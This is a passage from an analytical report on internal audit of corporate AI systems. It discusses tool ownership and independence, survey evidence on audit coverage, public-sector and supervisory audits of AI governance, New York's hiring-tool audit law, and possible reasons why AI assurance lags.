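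A second model is therefore useful for finding contracts to read, but its agreement with the first should not replace the random sample. The auditor should also check the AI inventory to see which model her assistant runs on. If the invoice system uses the same one, both may misread the same supplier's layout, and her test would confirm the error. The same problem arises in the audit department if one model drafts the working papers and then does the quality review.

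### Who gives assurance over the control functions' own tools

Suppose the auditor's duplicate-invoice script works so well that she runs it every night. The accounts manager asks for the results each morning and, after a few months, stops her clerks' check for duplicates. Internal audit is now operating a payment control. If a software update renames a field and the script stops finding anything, the accounts department will assume there are no duplicates, and no independent auditor will test the script, because it belongs to audit.

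The head of audit should hand the script to the accounts manager, with engineers to maintain it. Audit staff who did not build it can then test it like any other control. The IIA presumes that auditors are not objective about work they were recently responsible for, so those who ran the script have to wait twelve months before testing it.

Compliance and risk teams own AI systems permanently more often than internal audit does. At a bank, compliance might choose the threshold for money-laundering alerts, review the alerts and report how many proved correct. That report would leave out customers who scored below the threshold. To look for missed cases, internal audit can have experienced investigators review a random sample of those customers without seeing their scores.

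| Tool | Owner | Who tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Money-laundering screening | Head of compliance | Internal audit |
| The risk function's error monitoring | Head of risk | Internal audit |
| Duplicate-invoice script, after the handover | Accounts manager | Auditors who did not build it |
| Internal audit's contract assistant | Head of audit | Another team each year; external assessors periodically |

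Internal audit's own AI tools are the difficult ones to test. The IIA's standards require an external quality assessment of the audit function at least every five years. The assessors can pick a few finished audits, trace AI-assisted findings back to the original records and look for anything the tool missed. But a vendor may replace the model several times between assessments, so someone else has to test the tool in the meantime.

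The risk function may have people with the skills to test internal audit's AI tools, but internal audit also examines the risk function, so each would have a reason to go easy on the other. A group of companies could instead use auditors from a sister company, and a smaller company could pay an outside specialist for a few days. The audit committee lacks the time and usually the skills to test a tool itself, but it can approve the choice of tester, receive the results directly and ask which conclusions in the past year depended on AI.

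None of this works unless the audit department lists its own AI tools in the company's inventory. Because so much use is ad hoc, some audit departments probably have shadow AI of their own.

### Must auditors use AI to be able to audit it?

Many in the profession treat using AI in their own work as an obvious step, and fear of falling behind is common. *Internal Audit's Evolution from Watchdog to Strategic Partner Reaches an AI Crossroads* (2026) reports that 56% of internal audit teams surveyed by Optro, a software vendor, named lagging on AI as their top strategic risk. Optro benefits if auditors conclude that they need more software.

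The claim has some merit. An auditor who has seen an assistant cite a clause that an amendment had removed will ask better questions about the invoice system. Volume is another reason for audit teams to use AI, since nobody can review 3,800 postings a month by hand.

But auditors have long examined foundries and trading desks without running one. The most useful tests of the invoice system are matching a random sample to orders and deliveries and trying to make a forbidden change, and neither requires the auditor to use AI. Twice as many auditors in Gartner's poll used AI for drafting reports as for audit testing, and such ordinary use teaches them little about thresholds, access rights or logs.

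*AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?* (Loupe, 2026) reports that 90% of audit functions use AI and 77% include AI assessments in their plans. These figures do not show whether the functions that use AI produce better assessments, and no survey or experiment described here compares the audits of people who use AI with those of people who don't.

The claim is more plausible for a team as a whole than for each of its members. At least one person on the team should have measured an AI tool's output against known answers. She could learn to do this in about three days through the contract exercise.

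## Where the work has stalled, and the explanations offered

Companies rarely publish their internal audit reports, so outsiders cannot tell how many AI systems auditors have tested or what they found. The evidence comes from surveys of audit leaders, audits of public bodies, supervisors' reviews of financial firms and a few field studies. Most of it suggests that many organisations have written AI policies and far fewer have checked whether the policies work, but the reasons for this are much less certain.

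### What European audit leaders report

The most detailed survey is the Chartered IIA's *Risk in Focus 2027*, a joint project of 13 European institutes of internal auditors. In it, 797 heads of audit and senior auditors answered seven questions about 16 risks between 2 March and 7 April 2026. The table shows where three of those risks ranked.

| Question | Digital disruption, including AI | Cybersecurity | Fraud |
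|---|---|---|---|
| Is it among your five biggest risks? | 2nd | 1st | 13th |
| How severe is it? | 2nd | 1st | 13th |
| How mature is your organisation's management of it? | 16th | 2nd | 11th |
| Is it among the five that take most audit time? | 8th | 1st | 6th |
| How adequate is audit coverage? | 12th | 3rd | 4th |
| How sure are you that coverage is proportionate to the risk? | 15th | 7th | 3rd |
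| Does the new audit plan cover it more than the last one? | 1st | 2nd | 6th |

The underlying scores are less extreme than these ranks. Digital disruption scored 2.87 out of 5 for maturity, just below the level at which departments coordinate their management of a risk. Financial risk, the most mature, scored 4.16. On a scale from 1 to 7, audit leaders gave their coverage of digital disruption 3.83 for adequacy and 4.11 for proportionality, so they consider it mediocre. They also expect it to improve, since 57% said the new plan had more coverage and only 4% said it had less.

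Besides AI, the category includes system failures and competition from new technology, so an audit head worried about losing customers to a rival's software gives the same answer as one worried about a faulty hiring tool. The survey therefore can't show how much of the weak coverage concerns AI systems.

The survey allows a rough check on what coverage depends on. If auditors followed the risk, the risks that leaders rank highest would have the most adequate coverage. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings have the same order, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Across the 16 risks, the rank correlation between the size of a risk and the adequacy of its coverage is almost exactly 0, while the correlation between maturity and adequacy is about 0.56. Excluding mergers, where a fifth of respondents did not know how mature their organisation was, the figures are −0.22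 and 0.69.

So auditors are most satisfied with their coverage of risks that managers already handle well. Sixteen risks are too few for a precise estimate, and causation could go in either direction. Good controls are easier to audit, but decades of audits may also have improved financial controls.

### Having AI in the audit plan

Loupe reported in November that 77% of internal audit functions include AI assessments in their plans. According to his biography in *AI to IA*, an IIA presentation, Loupe was then a principal in the risk advisory practice of BDO, an accounting firm that sells this kind of work. The figure may well be right, and it does not contradict the European results, because auditors can include a subject in their plans without giving it much attention.

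Suppose one manufacturer's auditor spends five days reading the company's AI policy and interviewing the person who wrote it, but doesn't look at any AI outputs. Another follows the plan set out earlier, with 80 days for AI, a governance audit and individual audits of only four of the 152 known systems, chosen because they carried the most risk. Both companies would count towards the 77%.

Whether coverage is adequate depends on which systems the auditor examined, whether she tested results or only documents, and how much has changed since. A more useful survey question would be how many AI systems had their outputs compared with independently established answers in the past year. Klokner (2026) writes in *AI in the Audit Room* that most organisations have an AI policy but far fewer test it. Internal audit often finds the errors, but only after the output has reached the board, a regulator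 or the public.

### How far to trust the surveys

Small changes in survey wording can change these figures a lot. In an Optro survey, 25% of audit leaders said their teams actively used AI, 52% said they were experimenting or running pilots, and 23% said they did not use it. Gartner (2026) found that 93% used it to some extent. If pilots count as use, the Optro figure rises to 77%, and the months between the two surveys could explain some of the remaining 16-point gap.

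Survey results on visibility into AI use differ widely. Optro found that 90% of organisations said they had visibility into their use of AI, including shadow AI and vendors' systems. Another Optro survey, summarised in TechIntelPro's *Optro 2026 Risk Intelligence Report* (2026), found that only 25% had comprehensive visibility into how employees used AI, although 85% had built AI into their core operations. The word "comprehensive" may account for much of the difference. But only 67% of organisations in the first survey carried out formal risk assessments, so at least 23% claimed visibility into their AI without formally assessing its risks.

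Organisations also tend to overrate their own readiness. O'Bannon (2026), in *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI*, reports that only 27% of enterprises were ready, against the 74% that said they were. Even if every ready enterprise said so, almost two-thirds of the claims were wrong. That result depends on one particular test of readiness, though, and the profession hasn't agreed on one.

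Optro, formerly called AuditBoard, has a commercial interest in the answers. *More Internal Audit Teams Are Embracing AI* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that Optro's newest survey, published on 1 December, found growing use of AI in internal audit and growing concern that the profession may be falling behind. The concern is mainly about auditors' own use of AI, and a team could catch up on that without auditing any of the company's systems. The IIA has an interest too, because alarming results support its members' requests for staff. These interests don't make the figures wrong, but evidence from people who don't share them deserves more weight.

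### What public auditors found

Public auditors publish their findings and usually have legal powers to obtain records. In *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025), the Australian National Audit Office judged the tax office's arrangements for adopting AI only partly effective. The tax office had 43 AI models in use in May 2024. It had not completed data ethics assessments for 74% of its models in use.

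That result is more informative than a survey answer. If a survey had asked a tax official whether the office assessed the ethics of its AI, the official could truthfully have said yes, because the office had a process for doing so. The auditors compared that process with a list of models and counted the gaps, which they could do without knowing how any of the models worked.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the agencies' AI inventories in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Twenty agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only five had provided complete information on each use, and the other 15 inventories contained gaps or errors. In a separate 2024 review, the GAO found that the Department of Homeland Security had listed two cybersecurity uses, one of which officials said was not AI.

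Unlike most companies, these agencies were legally required to keep an inventory. The requirement produced lists but did not make them accurate, so the later growth of the federal inventory to more than 3,600 uses is weak evidence that agencies now know what AI they have.

Homeland Security's inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, reported in January 2025 that the department had issued guidance, appointed a chief AI officer and set up working groups, but had not carried out its AI strategy effectively because it lacked an implementation plan. Someone who checked only for policies and named officials would have rated the department well.

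Unlike companies, however, public bodies have to follow government-wide rules on AI and face no competitor that might release a product first. These audits also describe 2023 and 2024, before most organisations used agents, and the auditors may have chosen those bodies because they expected problems.

### What supervisors found at banks

Financial supervisors can compare many firms, but they usually publish only totals. In *Beware the gap* (2024), the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, reviewed 624 AI uses at 23 banks, lenders, insurers and financial advisers. Nearly half of the firms had no policies that considered fairness or bias towards consumers, and even more had none on telling consumers about the use of AI. ASIC was concerned that firms were adopting AI faster than they were updating their governance.

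The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed 118 firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Three-quarters already used AI, but 46% said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, while 34% reported a complete understanding. The firms linked their partial understanding mainly to models from outside suppliers. These answers are self-reported, so they may be unreliable, but a firm has little reason to exaggerate its ignorance to its supervisor, and the true figure for partial understanding may be higher.

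In Singapore, MAS reviewed selected banks in mid-2024 and published the good practices it saw, which included AI inventories and oversight groups drawn from several departments. The review is a useful source of ideas, but it provides little evidence of how common the practices are, because MAS chose the banks and was looking for practices that others could copy.

The supervisors mostly examined policies, structures and processes. Their published findings do not show how often a bank's AI gives a wrong answer, or how often its internal auditors would notice.

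### An audit at AstraZeneca

*Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) reports on 12 months of observing the drug company AstraZeneca as it prepared for and went through an audit of its AI. The audit compared the company's conduct with its ethical principles. The main difficulties were organisational, whereas much of the earlier research had concentrated on technical matters, such as how to measure bias.

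The company had to agree on common standards across departments used to making their own decisions. It had to decide which systems the audit covered, which is hard when nobody has settled what counts as AI. It also had to explain the audit to staff and get them to change how they worked. Measuring whether the audit improved anything was also a problem.

A company that had audited factories and clinical trials for decades would have met most of these difficulties before. This is encouraging because audit teams already have some of the experience they need. But this is only one company, which is large and heavily regulated, chose to be audited, and funded Mökander's doctoral research. Companies that refuse such audits may have other problems.

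### New York's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for racial and sex bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. An outsider can't tell whether each of the other 373 employers is exempt or ignoring the law. Some do not use such tools, and the law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. The manufacturer could argue that its recruiters make the final choice, although they see only the applicants whom the system ranks highest.

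For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in these audits. They concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing system. It did not clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor, and auditors struggled to get the data they needed.

The New York State Comptroller then examined how the city enforced the law. The city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential cases, according to a report published in December 2025. Since both teams looked at the same companies, the difference must come from how they did the review or read the law.

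These were outside auditors testing for one kind of harm under one city's law. Internal auditors can usually get their own company's data more easily and don't depend on a statute to define their scope.

### Do auditors lack the skills?

Lack of skill is probably the most common explanation. In a joint survey by the IIA and AuditBoard, fewer than 40% of practitioners thought their function was adequately prepared to detect fraud committed with AI. Detecting fraud is a different task from auditing a company's own AI systems, though, and a team could be good at spotting forged invoices without knowing how to test a hiring tool.

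The figure also measures confidence rather than ability, and a cautious team that has tested several systems may be less confident than one that has never tried. The other evidence suggests that skills play a smaller role. The Australian auditors found their most telling result by comparing a list of models with a list of assessments, and AstraZeneca's main problems were not technical. In New York, specialist auditors existed but lacked data and a clear definition of their task.

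Some work needs specialists, such as measuring an AI grader's errors or testing a group of agents together. But any experienced auditor could test whether people follow their organisation's AI policy, so a shortage of specialists does not explain why so many organisations fail to do it.

In an April 2026 poll by Optro, 61% of audit leaders said they were concentrating on retraining existing staff rather than changing headcount, which should make the skills explanation easier to test. If skills are the main obstacle, coverage should improve noticeably over the next year or two at companies that train their auditors, and less at others.

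### Are there too few auditors?

The IIA's *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026) surveyed audit heads between 23 October and 2 December 2025. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Audit report card*, 18% of the 373 who answered said their staff had shrunk that year, up from 11% in 2024 and close to the 19% recorded during the financial crisis in 2009. Morrison's *Internal Audit Function* (2026) notes that 84% of respondents were from the United States. Optro's *Focus on the Future 2026* found that 57% of audit functions had kept the same number of staff, although their duties had grown, and that 43% had flat budgets and 18% had budget cuts.

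A small team has little time for a new subject. The IIA's *Internal Audit Is Being Asked to Do More with Less* reports that cybersecurity and IT together take about 20% of audit effort in most sectors and 15% in manufacturing. If the manufacturer has five auditors with 200 working days each, 15% is 150 days for all its technology. The 80 days proposed for AI would leave 70 for all other technology audits, including backups and access rights.

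Still, staff numbers do not explain how auditors divide their time. European audit leaders ranked fraud 13th and governance and corporate reporting 14th among their risks, yet both took more audit effort than digital disruption. Some of that time is hard to reassign. In North America, overseeing compliance with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on financial reporting controls, is a primary responsibility for 80% of audit functions at listed companies. The shortage may therefore be of uncommitted time, and hiring another auditor would not help if the finance director gave her the same work as the others.

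The Chartered IIA asks audit heads what they could stop doing in areas where controls are already strong. For the manufacturer, that might mean testing payment approvals every second year and using the time saved to audit the system that ranks applicants. The audit committee should agree to this trade-off openly, because failing to catch a payment fraud would otherwise look like negligence.

### Do auditors lack agreed criteria?

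The IIA, which would write the criteria, supports this explanation. It said it had not issued a binding requirement on AI because there is no agreed practice. Cybersecurity has such a requirement and ranks third in audit coverage, but the requirement took effect less than a month before the European survey opened, so it can't have produced much of that coverage.

Public auditors have managed without a common standard. The Australian auditors could use the tax office's own commitments as criteria, and the GAO wrote its own accountability framework for AI in 2021. A company's auditors can also work without a common standard if the company has written down what it will accept. Many companies have not, and 63% of the breached organisations in IBM's 2025 study had no finished AI governance policy. At such a company, probably nobody has decided how many wrong postings are too many, so the auditor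 can report an error rate but not whether it is acceptable.

A checklist agreed across the profession would help less than the companies asking for one may expect. New York set its audit criteria by law, but few audits were published because each employer decided whether the law applied to it. The manufacturer's finance director could act this month to set a limit on wrong postings, without waiting for the IIA.

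### Inventories, owners, access and mandate

Of the explanations offered, missing inventories have the best evidence, because the GAO found the gaps by examining the records. Without a complete inventory, an auditor can't give a conclusion about the company as a whole. Completing one can take a long time, but nearly every company already knows about a few systems that matter, such as a hiring tool, and the auditor can start with those.

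Unclear ownership is a plausible explanation but is less well documented. In the survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, most firms reported three or more people or bodies accountable for AI. Senior managers in UK finance are personally accountable, so ownership is unlikely to be clearer elsewhere. AstraZeneca's independent departments are another example of unclear ownership. Neither study measured whether systems with a single owner had fewer errors or more useful audits, and *Risk in Focus* included no question about owners.

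Access was an obstacle for New York's outside auditors. It is less of an obstacle for internal auditors, even when a vendor runs the model, because they can test its results on the company's own invoices or applications. When internal auditors can't get their company's logs, it is more likely because a manager won't release them or nobody kept them.

A weak mandate seems the least likely general explanation. Morrison reports that most heads of internal audit in the IIA survey had a direct reporting line to the board, usually through the audit committee. This gives them the formal standing to put AI in their plans, and most apparently do. The problem may be when managers involve them and for what work. In the joint IIA and AuditBoard survey, 51% of audit functions advised management on AI governance or policy. Such advice can improve a system before launch, but if it uses all the time set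 aside for AI, the board hears that audit is "involved" but gets no assurance.

### Which explanation fits best

Unfinished controls in the business explain more of this evidence than any single weakness inside internal audit. They fit the European figures, where the adequacy of coverage follows maturity rather than risk, as well as the tax office's missing assessments, the federal inventories and the organisational problems at AstraZeneca. If a company has no named owner, error limit or log, even a highly skilled auditor can report little at first except that these are missing.

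This explanation is convenient for auditors because it puts the blame on managers, but it leaves out the fact that auditors can test results before controls are mature. A report showing that 3% of automatic postings are wrong may persuade a finance director to set a limit sooner than another memo about governance would. Teams that postpone AI audits until the controls are ready probably help keep them immature. Postponing is easier when teams have already promised their time to other audits, and they can give lack of confidence as a respectable reason.

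Nobody has tested these explanations by changing one of the proposed causes. A group of companies could do so fairly cheaply. Half of the companies might give their audit teams ten days of AI training, while managers at the other half set error limits and name owners for their five riskiest systems. After a year, the same outside reviewers could assess both groups, counting the systems each audit team had tested and the serious errors it had found.

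### Where the work succeeded

The clearest successes come from the public audits. The Australian auditors had a list of models, a commitment they could compare it with and a legal right to the records, and they produced a figure that the tax office could act on. The New York State Comptroller's auditors had even less to work with. They repeated a review that another agency had already finished and found many more potential violations. Neither success depended on advanced AI skills or a large new body of standards.

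Cybersecurity is the best comparison within companies. Like AI, it was once a fast-changing technical subject that general auditors found difficult, and it now ranks first for audit effort and second for maturity. Companies have had longer to build cybersecurity controls, and laws in several countries require someone to check them. The Chartered IIA warns that auditors' attention to cybersecurity may reflect pressure from regulators and boards as much as the risk itself. AI may get the same attention once boards start asking for it, and the planned increase in coverage suggests that some already have.

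Published successes by companies' own audit teams are mostly anecdotes. In an IIA podcast, Nancy Humm describes how her audit department moved from general awareness of AI to hands-on training, so that its auditors could both use AI and audit it. In The IIA's *The Catalyst for Strong AI Governance*, Barham compares controls to a car's brakes, which give the driver confidence because she knows she can stop. He wants internal audit to help set such limits early. Both approaches are sensible, but accounts like these don't include how many errors the auditors found or the limits prevented.

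A department like Humm's could measure the effect of its training with a few days' work. Before the course, each auditor would review the file of an AI system with ten planted faults, such as a threshold nobody approved, an untested prompt change and an accuracy figure that leaves out the difficult cases. After the course, each would review a different file of similar difficulty, and half of the auditors would take the two files in the opposite order. If the average auditor found four faults before the course and seven after, the head of audit would have better evidence of the training's effect than any survey of her team's confidence.
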